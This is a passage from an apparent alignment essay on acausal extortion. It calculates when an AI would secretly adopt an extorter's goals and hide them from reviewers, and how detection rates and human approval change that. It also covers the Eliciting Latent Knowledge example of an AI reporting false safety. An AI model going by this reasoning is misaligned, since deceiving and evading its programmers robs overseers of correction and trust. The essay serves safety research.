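The chance of discovery doesn't necessarily discourage the AI from trying to give in. For the AI that must either give up a future worth 100 or risk an outcome worth −9,900, refusing is worth R = 100 − 10,000q, where q is the chance that refusing leads to the bad outcome. If reviewers catch the change and reverse it, the AI is back where it would have been had it refused, so it loses nothing by trying. Now suppose they catch nine attempts in ten, and each discovery leaves the principals worse off by a further 100 because they can no longer trust the AI. A successful attempt is worth 0, so an attempt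 is worth 0.9 × (R − 100) on average. This is more than R only when q is above 10%. If nobody is checking, the threshold is 1%.

Requiring human approval also gives the final decision to people, who know so little about distant minds that extorters have little reason to threaten them. But reviewing takes time. If an AI proposed 1,000 large steps a day and each took half an hour to review, its principals would need about 63 reviewers working eight-hour days.

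The approval must also come from the real principals. Yudkowsky warns against designs in which an AI's beliefs about its surroundings are enough to cause a catastrophe. He suggests a check that depends on a direct signal, such as a switch the programmers can press. A distant superintelligence can't press that switch, even if it changes what the AI believes about the programmers.

An AI that acts on its own judgement would eventually have to decide how to treat other civilizations, so an exclusion could only postpone the problem. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while both are uncertain about the future, so an AI that waited could miss them. Developers might build a confined AI first and lift the exclusion in a later system, but they would need some way to tell that the later system could handle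 the subject, and they couldn't learn this by watching an AI that never thought about it.

### Is the scenario a counterexample?

The standard a design has to meet determines whether it must deal with acausal extortion. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it fails.

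"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond, where people judge the AI's plans by watching the camera footage it predicts. A builder proposes training the AI to answer questions about simple cases where people know the truth, hoping it will also be honest about harder ones. A breaker replies that the AI might learn to say what a person watching the footage would believe. It would give the same answers in training as an honest AI, but it would report that the diamond was safe even when it knew the footage was misleading.

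The builder can ask for more details and try to show that the case is implausible. But if the case is logically consistent and physically possible, the training method has to handle it, however unlikely it is. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another.

Christiano applies a similar test in *My research methodology*. In the comments, he says he treats a story of failure as basically plausible until someone shows it isn't. In one of his stories, an AI simulated the physical world in fine detail, including the computer it was running on. He rejected that version as impossible, but found that the problem remained when the AI used a simpler model.

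By this standard, Arbital's blackmail scenario is a counterexample to the proposal that an AI is safe if it shares its principals' goals. The essay is about preventing AIs from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction, and the extorted AI does both when it hides its new goals from its programmers. The counterexample works even if no extorter exists, as long as the AI thinks refusing has more than a 1% chance of causing the harm and chooses by comparing expected values. A builder could ask why an otherwise capable AI would believe this, and the breaker could answer that the AI is much better at physics than at decision theory.

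The scenario doesn't work against every proposal. If the builder added a rule that the AI must never deceive its programmers, whatever it expected to gain, the breaker would need a different case, such as one where the AI openly persuades them to pay. If the builder added an exclusion, the breaker could use Lorec's story. The builder could then point to the gap in step 4, which the breaker could fix by assuming a leaky block.

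One commenter on Christiano's essay compared wanting an AI not to deceive people with wanting it not to think about politics or distant superintelligences. Christiano replied that if a program he wrote began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, something would have gone wrong that seemed preventable. He didn't see why thinking about politics would be a failure. On that view, developers could let an AI think about distant agents as long as this never led it to deceive or harm anyone.

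### How much support does a strange concern need?

On Arbital, Christiano dismissed the related concern that a hostile superintelligence might escape from an AI's simulation of it. Parts of his argument also apply to extortion. *distant SIs*, a copy of the page with the blackmail scenario, identifies him as the commenter who objected and Yudkowsky as the one who replied.

He thought the danger would arise only if AI development on Earth were so slow that having an AI speculate about aliens was a much better way to make progress. He considered development that slow a dead end for other reasons. He argued that whether such an AI could judge its own robustness was a problem developers would have to solve anyway. He also said that a concern AI researchers will dismiss as crazy needs stronger support than other concerns. If people keep raising such concerns and they turn out to be unfounded, researchers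 will stop listening to the real ones and dismiss everyone who works on AI safety.

Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of an AI with enough computing power to be extremely dangerous, but with preferences that would lead it to do only a fraction of what it could. If it modelled a smaller, hostile mind without such limits, that mind might use the AI's computing power. He agreed that he wouldn't raise the subject early with people who already struggled to take AI risk seriously. He avoided scenarios involving nanotechnology for the same reason, although he thought the physics was straightforward.

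The two therefore disagreed more about whether the danger was real for a limited AI than about publicity. Christiano's later method also gives no weight to how strange a case sounds, so developers can consistently keep quiet about a scenario while checking designs against it.

His point about self-knowledge is a good answer to extortion by mistake. Suppose an AI concludes from an argument that refusing has a 20% chance of causing the threatened harm, but it knows that only one such argument in 1,000 is sound. If refusing is safe when the argument is unsound, the chance falls to 0.02%, and the AI refuses unless the threatened harm is more than 5,000 times as great as what it would lose by conceding. But if the threat is real and the 20% estimate is accurate, better self-knowledge confirms the estimate, and the AI still concedes.

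How much evidence a precaution needs also depends on how burdensome it is. Developers lose almost nothing by giving an early AI tasks that don't involve alien minds, so even a slight risk justifies doing so. A reflectively stable exclusion would take a research programme of its own, so asking for stronger evidence before starting one is more reasonable.
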